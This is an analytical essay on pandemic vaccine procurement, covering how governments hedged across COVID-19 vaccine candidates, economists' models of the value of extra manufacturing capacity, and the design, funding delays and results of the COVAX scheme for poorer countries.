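By the end of 2021, the United States had not authorised the vaccines from AstraZeneca, Novavax or Sanofi, although it had awarded the three companies $4.6 billion for manufacturing. The EU had not approved the vaccines from CureVac, Sanofi or Valneva by then either.

Insuring against having no vaccine meant paying for some that failed. If each vaccine had a 40% chance of success, a government that backed only one would have had a 60% chance of ending up with nothing. Backing six would have cut that risk to about 5% if their chances were independent, but the government would also have expected to pay for three or four that failed. The chances were not independent, because several vaccines used the same technology, so six offered less protection than this.

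Manufacturing could fail even when a vaccine worked. Under a programme dating from 2012, the American government had reserved manufacturing capacity at Emergent BioSolutions, which it chose to make the active ingredient for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. In March 2021 the plant had to shut for four months because of poor manufacturing practices. Roughly 195 million Johnson & Johnson doses and 105 million AstraZeneca doses were reportedly destroyed because they were contaminated or had expired. Kremer and colleagues had warned that paying for capacity doesn't guarantee that it will be usable.

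Ordering multiple vaccines as insurance also led to surpluses when several succeeded. By April 2021 the United States had ordered 1.2 billion doses for about 265 million adults. By September the UK had secured access to 417 million, about six for each resident. By the end of 2021 EU countries had received 952 million doses and used 739 million of them, though they gave some of the rest to other countries.

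Options reduce the waste of buying unneeded doses. Moderna's first American contract gave the government the right, but not the duty, to buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each. That was $4.25 more than the price of the first 100 million, but the government could wait to see whether it needed the extra doses. Nearly half of the 4.6 billion doses in the EU's contracts were also optional. But options give a firm less certainty, and so less reason to build capacity early.

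The EU's largest firm order was 900 million Pfizer doses for 2022 and 2023. The Commission signed it in May 2021, months after the vaccine came into use, so it secured later supply and could not have sped up development. Demand then fell. In 2023 the Commission and Pfizer agreed to reduce the number of doses and spread deliveries until 2026, and member states paid a fee for the doses they gave up. Poland had already stopped taking deliveries, and Pfizer sued it for payment.

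Governments also cancelled orders outright. In September 2021 the British government ended its contract with the French company Valneva for about 100 million doses, accusing it of breaching its obligations. Valneva denied this, and its main trial produced good results the following month.

### Whether firms will believe the next promise

After the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10 faded, some governments withdrew funding, which left companies unable to recover their investments. Bown notes that this may have made firms less willing to act in 2020. In 2022 he judged that the United States had kept its 2020 promises, even to companies whose vaccines regulators had not authorised.

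More recent American decisions have weakened that record. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million, mainly for developing a bird flu vaccine. In August it announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA is the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines. Officials mainly cited doubts about the technology.

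The cancelled awards mostly paid for development as it happened. Moderna's also allowed the government to buy doses but did not oblige it to, so the cancellations did not break a promise to buy a finished vaccine. Government contracts commonly allow officials to stop work early. The 2020 agreements with Moderna, AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi all let the government withdraw for its own reasons, normally with some payment for work already done. Pfizer's agreement listed narrower grounds, such as the company abandoning the vaccine or regulators withdrawing their authorisation.

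A firm with pull funding has more to lose if the government cancels. A company paid at each milestone loses its future income but has already recovered much of what it spent, while a company waiting for payment on success recovers nothing. A firm that spends $100 million for a 50% chance of success needs a reward of $200 million to break even if it trusts the buyer completely. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that a future government will refuse to pay, it needs $250 million, and at 50% it needs $400 million.

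A buyer can lower this cost by putting the money in escrow, signing a contract that courts can enforce, or letting an independent body decide whether a product qualifies. These protections matter most for products that need years of research. Pfizer won authorisation less than five months after signing its American contract, but a firm working on a malaria vaccine might have to trust the buyer through ten years and several changes of government.

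## Estimates of what more vaccine capacity would have been worth

By early 2021 the world had more capacity for making a new vaccine than ever before. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) argued that this was still far too little and put a dollar value on adding more. Some of these economists had been calling for more capacity since April 2020, when they urged the United States to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccine candidates. The country ended up spending about $18 billion on six.

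### How the model values capacity

The model starts from the harm the pandemic did each month. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that the world would lose $12 trillion of output over two years, or $500 billion a month. Castillo and colleagues doubled the monthly figure to $1 trillion to allow for deaths, illness and lost schooling.

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* then models how vaccination reduces the harm. Countries vaccinate old people and health workers first, so covering the first quarter of a population removes 40% to 60% of that country's harm. The harm stops once coverage reaches 70%. The value of a given amount of capacity is the harm it prevents over the 24 months to the end of 2022.

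In the main case, the world has capacity for 3 billion courses a year, half of it ready in January 2021 and half in April. A course is all the doses one person needs, usually two. Factories make 375 million courses in the first three months and 250 million a month after that. Vaccinating 70% of the world requires about 5.4 billion courses, so it takes 23 months. Rich countries finish in half that time because the model allocates courses according to signed contracts, and they had signed a disproportionate share.

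| Capacity, in courses a year | Total benefit | Added by the last billion | Months to vaccinate 70% of rich countries | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion | 31.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 16.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 9.0 | 17.6 |
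| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The headline figure of $5,800 a course is the average from dividing $17.4 trillion by 3 billion courses. A buyer deciding whether to add capacity should use the third column, which shows the value of each addition. Going from 2 to 3 billion courses is worth $2.4 trillion, or $2,400 a course. Each further billion is worth less because the people at greatest risk have already had their doses by then, and each increase in capacity shortens the wait by less than the one before.

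The $17.4 trillion is also the value of the vaccines, not of the contracts to buy them, because it compares vaccination with two years of no vaccination. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to valuing early investment. It models all 3 billion courses of capacity being ready in January, then the same capacity being ready three months later, as might have happened if firms had waited for trial results. The delay cost $3 trillion, because each month of delay adds about a month of the pandemic's full harm.

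Purchase contracts should be credited only with the part of those three months that they caused. Ahuja and colleagues thought that the 2020 purchase agreements probably did little to strengthen firms' incentives, since a firm with a working vaccine could expect to sell it at a similar price without an agreement. They thought the agreements did reduce uncertainty and may have helped firms raise money. Even a small effect would be valuable, though, since in the model the gain would be about $230 billion if the contracts brought the world's capacity forward by one week.

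### Adding another billion courses

Castillo and colleagues also estimated what governments could still gain by ordering more in early 2021. The table shows the value per course of adding capacity for another billion courses a year.

| Capacity already in place | Extra capacity ready in April 2021 | Extra capacity ready in July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion courses a year | $1,940 | $1,273 |
| 3 billion | $989 | $576 |
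| 4 billion | $540 | $257 |

In the main case, an extra billion courses of vaccine capacity ready in July is worth $576 billion, or $576 a course, and the world finishes vaccinating more than four months sooner. Buyers had been paying firms between $6 and $40 a course, so even the highest price was about a fourteenth of that value. Penalties for lateness can't make up the difference, because a firm would go bankrupt long before it had paid the full cost of a delay.

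The value of extra capacity was so far above its cost that it was worth buying even if it would probably arrive late. At $40 a course, capacity for a billion courses costs $40 billion. If that capacity is worth $576 billion when it arrives by July and nothing otherwise, its expected value exceeds its cost as long as the chance of arriving on time is above 40 ÷ 576, or about 7%.

This calculation understates the investment's net benefit for two reasons. Capacity that arrived in September would still have had some value. The world also needs the same 5.4 billion courses however fast it makes them, so part of the $40 pays for doses somebody would have bought later anyway.

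In other ways it is too generous:

- The $40 is a price from contracts that firms had already signed. A factory built in a hurry, during a shortage of equipment, could cost far more. At $200 a course, the chance of success would have to be 35%.
- New capacity may take materials from existing plants. If half of the new output simply replaced output lost elsewhere, the required chance would rise to as much as 14%.
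- The benefit goes to the whole world, while one government may pay. If a government paid the entire bill and its own residents received a tenth of the benefit, it would need a 69% chance for the investment to pay at home.

A single government could therefore reasonably turn down an investment that would have been an excellent deal for the world.

### How many vaccines to back

In 2020, the harder problem was that nobody knew which vaccines would work. Ahuja and colleagues developed a method for choosing, before the trials ended, how many candidates to support and how much capacity to build for each.

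They assumed that a vaccine could fail in four ways. There was a 10% chance that no COVID-19 vaccine would work. Familiar technologies then had a 20% chance of failing, while mRNA, which regulators had never approved for use in people, had a 40% chance. Each variant of a technology had a 20% chance of failing. A candidate already in late trials also had a 50% chance of failing for reasons of its own, such as side effects or manufacturing problems. A late-stage vaccine made from inactivated virus, a familiar technology, therefore had a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28.8% chance of success.

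Because candidates share some of these hurdles, adding a second vaccine of the same kind helps less than adding one of a different kind. Two late-stage inactivated vaccines, each with a 28.8% chance of success, give a 43.2% chance that at least one succeeds. Replacing one of them with a viral-vector vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into cells and also has a 28.8% chance, raises this to 48.4%. The next best addition is an mRNA vaccine, although its individual chance is only 21.6%. No portfolio can exceed 90%, because of the risk that no vaccine works at all.

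A simplified version of the calculation for the United States shows when to stop adding vaccine candidates. Suppose each firm builds capacity for 250 million courses in three months, or a billion a year. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that capacity costs $10 per annual course, so each plant costs $10 billion. Their estimates imply that having this much working capacity three months early was worth about $557 billion to the United States. The gain from adding a candidate is that sum multiplied by the increase in the chance that at least one candidate succeeds.

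| Candidate added | Chance that it works | Chance that at least one works | Expected gain from adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactivated virus, late trials | 28.8% | 28.8% | $160 billion |
| Viral vector, late trials | 28.8% | 48.4% | $109 billion |
| mRNA, late trials | 21.6% | 58.4% | $56 billion |
| Second inactivated virus, late trials | 28.8% | 65.8% | $41 billion |
| Protein vaccine, middle-stage trials | 18.4% | 70.8% | $28 billion |

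Each of the five is worth far more than the $10 billion it costs. The eighth candidate adds 2.1 percentage points, worth about $12 billion, and the ninth adds 1.7 points, worth about $9 billion, so a buyer would stop at eight.

Ahuja and colleagues' full method recommends more candidates because it lets the buyer build small plants for weak candidates and large ones for strong candidates, and because it counts the benefit of having several successes. For the United States, as of August 2020, it recommended backing 27 candidates with a total capacity of 462 million courses a month, equal to about five and a half of the full-sized plants in the example. The expected working capacity was 98 million courses a month. The programme would cost $55.5 billion, or about $170 a person, and bring an expected benefit of $923 a person. On average, rich countries should have backed 18 candidates, middle-income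 countries seven and the poorest countries one.

The second half of that budget is much harder to justify than the first. Half the money would have brought the United States $775 of the $923 per person, about nine times its cost. The other half would have added $148 per person at a cost of $85, which leaves little room for error.

Ahuja and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if countries had followed their advice. Capacity for the five vaccines in wide use would have been 7.1 billion courses a year instead of 3.75 billion, and the world would have reached 70% coverage in October 2021 instead of June 2022. Their appendix estimates the added benefit at $1.1 trillion. Athey and colleagues report a gain of $1.7 trillion, using 3 billion courses as the actual capacity.

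A government would pay more for such a portfolio than it costs to build, because the price must be high enough for the weakest candidate to break even. In a version by Athey and colleagues, the government covers 85% of each $10 billion plant and pays a bonus on the first 250 million courses of any vaccine that succeeds. With five candidates, the weakest has an 18.4% chance of success and needs a bonus of $33 a course to recover its $1.5 billion share of the plant. With 15, the weakest has a 9.2% chance and needs $66, and the government's expected cost rises from $53 billion to $177 billion.

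Those ten extra candidates raise the chance of at least one success by 15 percentage points, so they are worth the extra $124 billion only if a success is worth at least $825 billion. Athey and colleagues argue that it is, because they value three months of acceleration at $1.6 trillion. But that is a worldwide gain, and the plants in the example are sized for the United States alone, where the gain is only $557 billion. The American gain would exceed $825 billion if Ahuja and colleagues had not halved the pandemic's harm to allow for better treatments and other measures, a reduction they later judged too optimistic for late 2020.

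Ahuja and colleagues gave no candidate more than a 29% chance of success, but they counted a vaccine as a success only if its maker could also produce it quickly on a large scale. Of the six vaccines that the United States backed, American regulators eventually authorised four and European regulators authorised another. By the end of March 2021, however, only Pfizer and Moderna had delivered more than 90 million doses each to the American government, and two out of six is close to the forecast.

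When Ahuja and colleagues halved the assumed risk of failure specific to each vaccine candidate, the American programme they recommended shrank to 25 candidates and about $40 billion, which is still more than twice what the government spent.

### How much depends on the harm estimate

Every benefit in Castillo and colleagues' model is proportional to the monthly harm, which they put at $1 trillion. Counting only lost output halves the harm, which reduces the value of the extra billion courses in July to $288 each and raises the break-even chance to 14%. By their calculation, other economists' estimates for the United States imply a global harm of $2.6 trillion or $3.5 trillion a month, and the larger figure would make the extra courses worth about $2,000 each. If the capacity were certain to arrive, it would be worth $40 a course even at a monthly harm of $70 billion.

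The conclusion therefore holds even if the estimate of the harm is far off. It depends more on the assumption that the harm continues at the same rate until people are vaccinated. With the extra capacity, the world reaches 70% in the summer of 2022 instead of near the end of that year, so part of the benefit depends on the pandemic still doing full damage in 2022. If economies had adapted by then, or if many people had gained immunity from infection, late capacity would have been worth less, but doses in early 2021 would have kept nearly all their value.

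The 70% threshold was also wrong. Later strains spread more easily, and the vaccines prevented serious illness better than they prevented transmission, so health experts dropped the fixed target and aimed for the widest possible coverage. If vaccinating 70% of people removed only 60% of the harm, the $576 would fall to about $350.

In Castillo and colleagues' main model, vaccinating the vulnerable first makes initial capacity worth more but additional capacity worth less, because early doses prevent more of the harm and leave less for later doses to prevent. When they instead treated every dose up to 70% coverage as equally valuable, the value of the first 3 billion courses of capacity fell from $17.4 trillion to $15.6 trillion, while the value of the extra billion in July rose from $576 to $839 a course.

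The amount of capacity the world would have had anyway matters more. In January and February 2021 factories were producing only 0.5 to 0.7 billion courses a year, far below the model's starting point, which seemed to strengthen the case for adding more. Output then grew quickly. According to Bown, four vaccines, from Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, yielded enough by the end of 2021 for roughly 3 billion people, and Chinese firms made a very large amount as well. The model's main case implies only about 2.6 billion courses from all producers that year. With hindsight, the row for 4 billion courses may be the better guide. In that row, the extra capacity in July is worth $257 a course, and the break-even chance at $40 is 16%, still low enough to make the investment attractive.

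### Whether money could have bought more

Estimates of the value of extra capacity don't show that anyone could have built it. Some commentators argued at the time that firms were already using every suitable factory, so more money would only have raised prices.

The strongest evidence for this is the shortage of materials that Bown describes. Many vaccine plants make the active ingredient in large tanks lined with disposable bags. ABEC, a major supplier, said in May 2021 that it needed 16 to 18 weeks to deliver bags, and that many customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months. A plant ordered in February 2021 might have had a building and staff by July but no bags. AstraZeneca made the problem worse by using the same equipment in each of its 20 plants around the world, which kept the vaccine consistent but made the plants depend on the same suppliers.

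If the supply of bags and filters is fixed, a government that pays for a new factory takes materials from another one. Athey and colleagues normally favor contracts for capacity over contracts for doses, because a new plant eventually serves other countries too, but accept that with fixed inputs countries would merely compete for factories instead of doses.

In their main results, Ahuja and colleagues assumed that capacity costs $10 for each course a year, however much the world orders. They also modeled a less flexible supply, in which the cost rises steeply with demand, and found that supply and demand balanced at about $40. At that price, the recommended capacity for the world fell by three quarters, and the net gain fell from $101 a person to $48. They still found that the United States should have backed 12 candidates, twice as many as it did.

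The shortage arose partly because no one had paid much to prevent it. Like vaccine makers, firms that make bags and filters may have no customers for a new production line once the pandemic ends. The American government did fund some suppliers directly, giving $32 million in October 2020 to Cytiva, which supplied many of the vaccine makers, and $13 million in April 2021 to a maker of filters. These sums are tiny beside the $1 trillion a month in the model. Bown suggests that contracts paying input makers to expand would have been better policy, but notes that in October 2020 officials couldn't have known which materials would run short, because nobody had made mRNA vaccines on a commercial scale.

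Some firms expanded a good deal within a year. Pfizer and BioNTech's highest announced production plan for 2021 was 2 billion doses, or a billion courses, and they supplied over 2.3 billion doses. They opened a new plant in Germany and hired five more contractors in Europe to fill vials. Moderna was much less successful. Merck was slow to convert its plants for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which suggests that a factory ordered in February or March 2021 was unlikely to be ready by July. The argument for spending on more capacity is therefore stronger for mid-2020, when suppliers still had time to respond, than for when the *Science* article came out.

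Castillo and colleagues replied that the need was "too urgent to take these contentions for granted". They wanted governments to invite firms to bid to expand capacity by building or converting lines, or getting more out of existing ones. The bids would have shown how much expansion was possible and at what price, and governments could have refused any that cost too much.

They also suggested getting more people vaccinated with the same output. In December 2020 Britain lengthened the gap between the two doses from four weeks to twelve to give more people a first dose quickly. Smaller doses would have had a similar effect where the active ingredient limited supply. Athey and colleagues cite simulations in which half-doses that were 80% as effective prevented a third more deaths than full doses, because twice as many people could have them. Full doses did equally well only when half-doses were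 40% as effective. Similarly, Castillo and colleagues calculated that a vaccine with 70% efficacy available at once is worth as much as one with 95% efficacy two months later.

Firms had little reason to test smaller doses, since a poor result could damage a product they were already selling. These trials cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, so governments could have paid for them even if success was unlikely.

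### Whether people would have taken the extra doses

In the model, people use every course that factories make until coverage reaches 70%. Coverage in the poorest countries stayed far below that. By June 2022, 54% of people in lower-middle-income countries had completed their first set of doses, compared with 13% in low-income countries. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that vaccination there seemed to be levelling off well below 70% even after supplies improved, and that Africa's first COVID-19 vaccine factory had no orders.

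Demand for vaccines was low in 2022 but may have been higher in early 2021. Surveys found that people in some poorer countries were more willing to be vaccinated than people in some richer ones, including the United States. By the time doses arrived in quantity, many people may have stopped seeing COVID-19 as a serious threat. If so, the delay reduced demand, which strengthens the case for adding capacity early and weakens the case for adding it in the second half of 2021.

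Weak demand in the poorest countries hardly changes the dollar totals, because the method gives those countries very little weight. Ahuja and colleagues value a life at $7 million in the United States and adjust that figure elsewhere in proportion to a country's average income. In their recommended programme, low-income countries receive $0.6 billion of a worldwide benefit of more than $1 trillion. If every life were valued equally, early doses for poor countries would be worth far more, and demand there would matter far more to the totals.

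Even with the lower values, vaccines for poor countries were worth much more than they cost. Athey and colleagues calculated that enough capacity to vaccinate 40% of people in every low-income country within a year, starting with those who would benefit most, would have been worth $350 a course at the start of 2021.

### Why governments spent less

Athey and colleagues consider several reasons why governments ignored the advice, some of which count against the advice itself. Their analysis had treated a dollar of public spending as costing a dollar, but the true cost is higher because raising taxes discourages work and investment. Officials may also have had private information about which candidates were likely to succeed, and so less need to back many. Athey and colleagues reply that better information would justify building more capacity for the likely winners, not spending less overall.

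Athey and colleagues also offer plausible speculation about reasons that have nothing to do with whether the advice was right. Politicians may have feared looking wasteful if a vaccine failed, or generous to drug companies if it succeeded. Experts in ordinary vaccine policy, who were used to careful spending, may have found it hard to think on the scale a pandemic required.

Three of the economists, including Kremer, served without pay on a group that advised on the design of COVAX, and Kremer was also a senior adviser to the World Bank on vaccines. One co-author worked at the World Bank and had some involvement in vaccine finance. The funders of the *Science* article included Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, and the Inter-American Development Bank. None of the disclosed roles involved a vaccine maker.

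A bigger limitation is that the same team produced nearly all of these estimates. Athey and colleagues point out that a simple calculation, in which harm shrinks as people are vaccinated, gives $17 trillion, close to the detailed model's $18.8 trillion, and they take this as a sign that the result is robust. But both calculations start from $1 trillion of harm a month for two years and end the harm at 70% vaccination coverage, so an error in either assumption would affect both results. Ahuja and colleagues have published their code, so others can test different assumptions.

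### Keeping factories in reserve

If the world can't expand vaccine capacity quickly during a pandemic, it can build some beforehand. Suppliers would have years to respond, so one country's order wouldn't take materials from another. Athey and colleagues propose keeping enough capacity to vaccinate a target share of the world within about six months. They would keep separate lines for several types of vaccine in case some fail, and stockpile general materials such as vials.

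Vaccinating 70% of 7.9 billion people in six months would take capacity for about 11 billion courses a year. At $10 per course of annual capacity, one set of factories would cost about $110 billion, and backup lines for other types of vaccine would add to that. Converting flu vaccine plants would lower the cost.

Athey and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which Rachel Glennerster and others estimated the return on a smaller outlay of $60 billion on vaccine factories and their suppliers, followed by $2.2 billion a year in expected production costs. Glennerster and others put the world's average loss from future pandemics at more than $300 billion a year, based on the size and frequency of past epidemics, and estimated that the investment would bring a net gain of $28 billion a year. If the factories last 20 years and the interest rate is 5%, the programme costs about $7 billion a year,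 so the gross benefit must be around $35 billion a year. The investment would still break even if the true benefit were a fifth of that.

The $300 billion is an average over many quiet years and a few disastrous ones. It depends heavily on how often the worst pandemics occur, which is the hardest thing to estimate from a short historical record. A government could pay for idle factories for decades without getting any benefit, which makes them easy to cut from a budget.

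Idle factories also have to work when they are needed, and the plant the American government had reserved at Emergent did not. A reserve therefore needs regular production and inspection as well as buildings. The plants could make routine vaccines in normal years, on condition that they switch to pandemic vaccines when a pandemic begins.

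## COVAX and pooled buying for poorer countries

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, poorer countries had to wait for rich countries to donate their spare vaccine. COVAX began in April 2020 to try to avoid a repeat. Rich and poor countries would buy COVID-19 vaccines together and share them by population, not by ability to pay. Gavi ran the purchasing, the WHO set the rules for sharing, and CEPI, a fund for developing vaccines against epidemics, paid for some of the research. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered 957 million.

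### How COVAX worked

*COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation for Gavi of the scheme's first two years, counts 193 participating countries. Some, mostly rich or upper-middle-income, were self-financing, meaning they paid for their own doses. COVAX's designers hoped these countries would join as insurance in case the vaccines they had ordered directly failed. Donors paid for the doses of 92 poorer countries through a fund called the COVAX AMC.

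Gavi used the money from both groups to sign advance purchase agreements with manufacturers. UNICEF and its counterpart for Latin America then placed the orders. Pooling let small countries spread their risk across several vaccines and saved manufacturers from negotiating with each country separately. But by the time the design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had made clear that they would not buy through COVAX, which weakened its bargaining power from the start.

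Under the WHO's sharing rule, every country would get enough doses for 20% of its people before any country got more. If COVAX had 11 million doses for two countries with populations of 10 million and 100 million, the smaller would get 1 million and the larger 10 million, enough for 10% of the people in each. Self-financing countries could sign an optional agreement that let them order doses for up to half their population. Cooper and colleagues report that several influential donors would not have joined without that option.

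Until September 2021, COVAX's allocation rule ignored doses that countries got elsewhere. COVAX allocated 270,000 doses to Britain for April to June 2021, although about 20% of its people had received a first dose by February and 60% by June. Gavi had legal obligations to every participant, lacked good data on other supplies, and did not want to penalise countries for finding their own vaccine. From the seventh round of allocations, COVAX gave priority to countries with low coverage.

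Allocating doses by population also sent some countries vaccines that they could not store or that their people did not want, and some countries refused them. A dose exchange would have let countries swap. Suppose one country has ultra-cold freezers but holds a million AstraZeneca doses that its people distrust, while another holds a million Pfizer doses and has no freezers. A swap would put 2 million doses to use without new production, though the countries would have to agree on an exchange rate because the Pfizer doses cost more. Members of COVAX's Shareholders Council, an advisory group, wanted to discuss how to design such an exchange, but the council had no formal role in Gavi's decisions.

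### An advance market commitment in name

Gavi's early plans combined contracts for individual vaccines with a guarantee open to the whole market, modelled partly on the pneumococcal commitment. Cooper and colleagues found that Gavi never set up the open guarantee. The COVAX AMC became a way to raise money from donors, and manufacturers received promises only through separate agreements.

Under an open offer, every firm would have known what it could earn from a successful vaccine. With separate agreements, each firm's incentive depended on what it negotiated and when. COVAX also had no fixed subsidy followed by a tail price, so we can infer little from the pneumococcal results about how COVAX should have performed.

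Cooper and colleagues still think Gavi made a reasonable choice. The pneumococcal scheme relied on a dedicated fund and legal arrangements that took years to complete, and a credible open offer for COVID-19 would have needed something similar within weeks. The AMC label also helped with fundraising by giving the new fund some credibility and making it easier for donors to transfer $187.5 million from the pneumococcal fund.

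COVAX's most effective contract worked more as upfront funding than as a purchase promise. In 2020 Gavi agreed to buy 200 million doses from the Serum Institute of India at $3 each, and paid half the price, $300 million, in advance. The Gates Foundation took on the financial risk because Gavi did not yet have the money. Both sides understood that the Serum Institute would use the payment to build capacity to make either the AstraZeneca or the Novavax vaccine. Cooper and colleagues describe the deal as push funding tied to a purchase commitment, and credit it with a substantial increase in world supply.

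### Money, contracts and doses

The table follows the donor fund and COVAX's contracts through the period when speed mattered most. The figures come from Cooper and colleagues.

| Date | Donor money | Purchase agreements | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | First appeal, for $2 billion, under way since June | Serum Institute, 200 million doses | None |
| December 2020 | $2.4 billion pledged, $0.4 billion received | AstraZeneca, 170 million doses | None |
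| January to early April 2021 | Appeal for a further $5 billion | Pfizer, 40 million doses | India in January, Ghana on 24 February, 38 million doses to 100 countries six weeks later |
| May to July 2021 | Further appeal for $3 billion, including $1 billion from the countries themselves | Moderna, Novavax, Johnson & Johnson and three Chinese firms; the US government arranges 500 million Pfizer doses | Small and irregular |
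| December 2021 | $10.1 billion pledged, $8.2 billion received | Access to up to 4 billion doses of ten vaccines | 957 million doses since January |

In 2021, the donor-funded countries received 833 million doses and the self-financing countries about 110 million, each group against a target of 950 million. Most of the shortfall therefore fell on the self-financing countries, which had other suppliers. But the poorer countries got most of their doses in the last quarter of the year. The annual total does not show this delay, and a country that received its full share in December had spent most of the year without protection.

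COVAX's first deliveries were fast by historical standards. The first reached Ghana less than three months after rich countries began vaccinating in December 2020. The important delay was between that first shipment and the bulk of the supply.

### What held up the doses

A lack of cash may have delayed some of COVAX's orders. Gavi's rules required it to have the money for any binding order, and its audit and finance committee at first stopped it from using its core funds while it waited for donors to pay. In December 2020 it was discussing up to 2 billion doses with manufacturers but had binding contracts for only 370 million. At the Serum Institute's $3 a dose, the $400 million that donors had paid in by then would have bought 133 million doses, and the $2.4 billion they had pledged would have bought 800 million. Some people involved told the evaluators that the lack of cash held up deals,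 but some senior insiders said that no finished deal had ever waited for money. COVAX didn't sign with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson until May 2021, months after it had substantial funds, so cash can't have been the main obstacle to those two contracts.

**Rich countries' earlier orders.** By August 2020, when COVAX's only agreement was with the Serum Institute, the American government already had deals with at least six developers for 800 million doses. Cooper and colleagues cite an analysis, which left out COVAX, that found the signing date was the best predictor of when a buyer got its doses. Price may have mattered too. COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 for a Pfizer dose, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. Selling COVAX's first 40 million Pfizer doses at the rich-country price would have brought in $564 million more. No manufacturer has admitted to putting COVAX last, but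 many of the evaluators' interviewees thought some had. Most of COVAX's contracts had no enforceable delivery dates, so it could do little about late deliveries.

**India's export halt.** The Serum Institute was due to supply 64% of the doses in COVAX's first three allocation rounds, for January to May 2021, with AstraZeneca supplying 30% and Pfizer 6%. India's government stopped vaccine exports in the spring, as a deadly second wave hit the country. By October the Serum Institute had supplied an estimated 867 million doses to India's own programme, far more than the 180 million that COVAX had committed to the country. COVAX's advance payment had therefore helped to expand production, but not for most of the people it was meant for. Cooper and colleagues consider the bet on the Serum Institute reasonable, because nobody else offered similar volumes for early 2021. RTI International's *Evaluation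 of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) also identifies dependence on a single source as the main reason for the shortage before 2022. Itad, the consultancy behind the earlier evaluation, also worked on this one, so the agreement between them adds only modest support.

**Liability.** Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits over side effects, so governments had to accept this liability before receiving doses, and some needed new legislation to do so. COVAX also set up a scheme to compensate people whom the vaccines seriously injured. The liability problem most clearly harmed refugees and others whom national programmes did not reach. COVAX had planned up to 50 million doses for them in 2021 but shipped 3.2 million, partly because aid agencies could not take on the legal risk and manufacturers were slow to waive it.

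By the end of 2021, low-income countries had received about 28 vaccine doses per 100 people, and COVAX had delivered 22 of them (79%). Only about 9% of people had received a first dose and about 5% were fully vaccinated, which suggests that countries had used roughly half their supply. Some of the rest had only just arrived. But Gavi had also expected the World Bank and others to pay for the refrigerators, staff and transport needed to give the doses, and its own $775 million programme for this began only in June 2021. In Senegal, COVAX's doses arrived after people had lost interest in vaccination.

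In the first half of 2021, poorer countries had too few doses, mainly because India halted exports and other manufacturers gave COVAX low priority. By December, many of the poorest countries couldn't use doses as fast as they arrived. More money for clinics in early 2021 would have produced few extra vaccinations then, but it would have helped countries use the doses that arrived later.

Donations, which the original design did not include, filled much of the gap and made up about half of what COVAX delivered in 2021. Gavi had to negotiate three-way agreements with donors and manufacturers, and some doses arrived close to their expiry dates. The American government arranged 500 million Pfizer doses in June and doubled that to a billion in September. These were easier to plan for because Pfizer made them specifically for COVAX.

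### Lives saved and doses left over

By 2 October 2023, COVAX had delivered 1.97 billion doses to 146 countries, 1.76 billion of them to the donor-funded group of countries, according to Gavi (2023). COVAX closed at the end of 2023. Nearly 550 million free doses went to African countries, according to World Economic Forum (2024).

The usual estimate is that COVAX's doses prevented 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries by the end of 2022. Health Policy Watch reports that this figure comes from modelling by researchers at Imperial College London, who credited COVAX's doses with preventing about three-quarters of the deaths that vaccines averted in low-income countries. Cooper and colleagues cite a separate modelling study by Watson and others, which found that vaccines from every source prevented 7.4 million deaths in the donor-funded countries in 2021 alone.

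The 2.7 million figure estimates the lives saved by all of COVAX's doses, including any that would have arrived without it. Donors sent about 30% of the doses they gave away in 2021 by other routes, and would probably have sent more that way if COVAX had not existed. If a third of COVAX's doses would have arrived anyway, at about the same time, then COVAX itself saved about 1.8 million lives. The one-third share is a guess, but the true share was probably smallest in the poorest countries, which had few other suppliers. COVAX made little difference in Brazil, which got 3% of its doses through COVAX and more than half through local production under licence.

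The figure does not isolate the effect of COVAX's purchase agreements either. Donated doses came mostly from orders that rich countries had placed for themselves, so much of COVAX's achievement in 2021 was distribution. That was valuable, but COVAX's own agreements had not led to the production of those doses.

Gavi (2023) reports that 57% of people in lower-income countries had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. If that average includes India, one of the donor-funded countries, it partly reflects vaccine India bought for itself. It also obscures coverage in the poorest countries, which was still far lower in mid-2022.

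COVAX then had more vaccine than it needed. It had signed contracts with many manufacturers in mid-2021 to replace the Indian doses, and demand fell as the purchased and donated doses arrived. Cooper and colleagues warned that the unwanted orders could cost several billion dollars. COVAX renegotiated some of them, and *Down To Earth*, citing *The Lancet*, reported in 2023 that COVAX still had billions of dollars unspent.

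### Would earlier money have worked?

Many people involved in COVAX believe that its design was sound but its money came too late. Rich countries signed first and received vaccines first. COVAX's one large early deal, with the Serum Institute, expanded capacity and supplied its first doses. A fund that already held several billion dollars in April 2020 could have signed more such deals before the queues formed.

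Others conclude that a promise to buy can't secure early doses when supply is scarce. Suppose a firm can make 100 million doses a month and has promised the first 600 million to rich countries. An order from COVAX for another 200 million, however well funded, adds nothing to output for the first six months, so COVAX gets its doses in months seven and eight. It can get them sooner only by outbidding countries that can afford far more. But if COVAX pays early for a new production line that makes 50 million doses a month, and owns the output, it gets its 200 million in the first four months of production without taking doses from other buyers.

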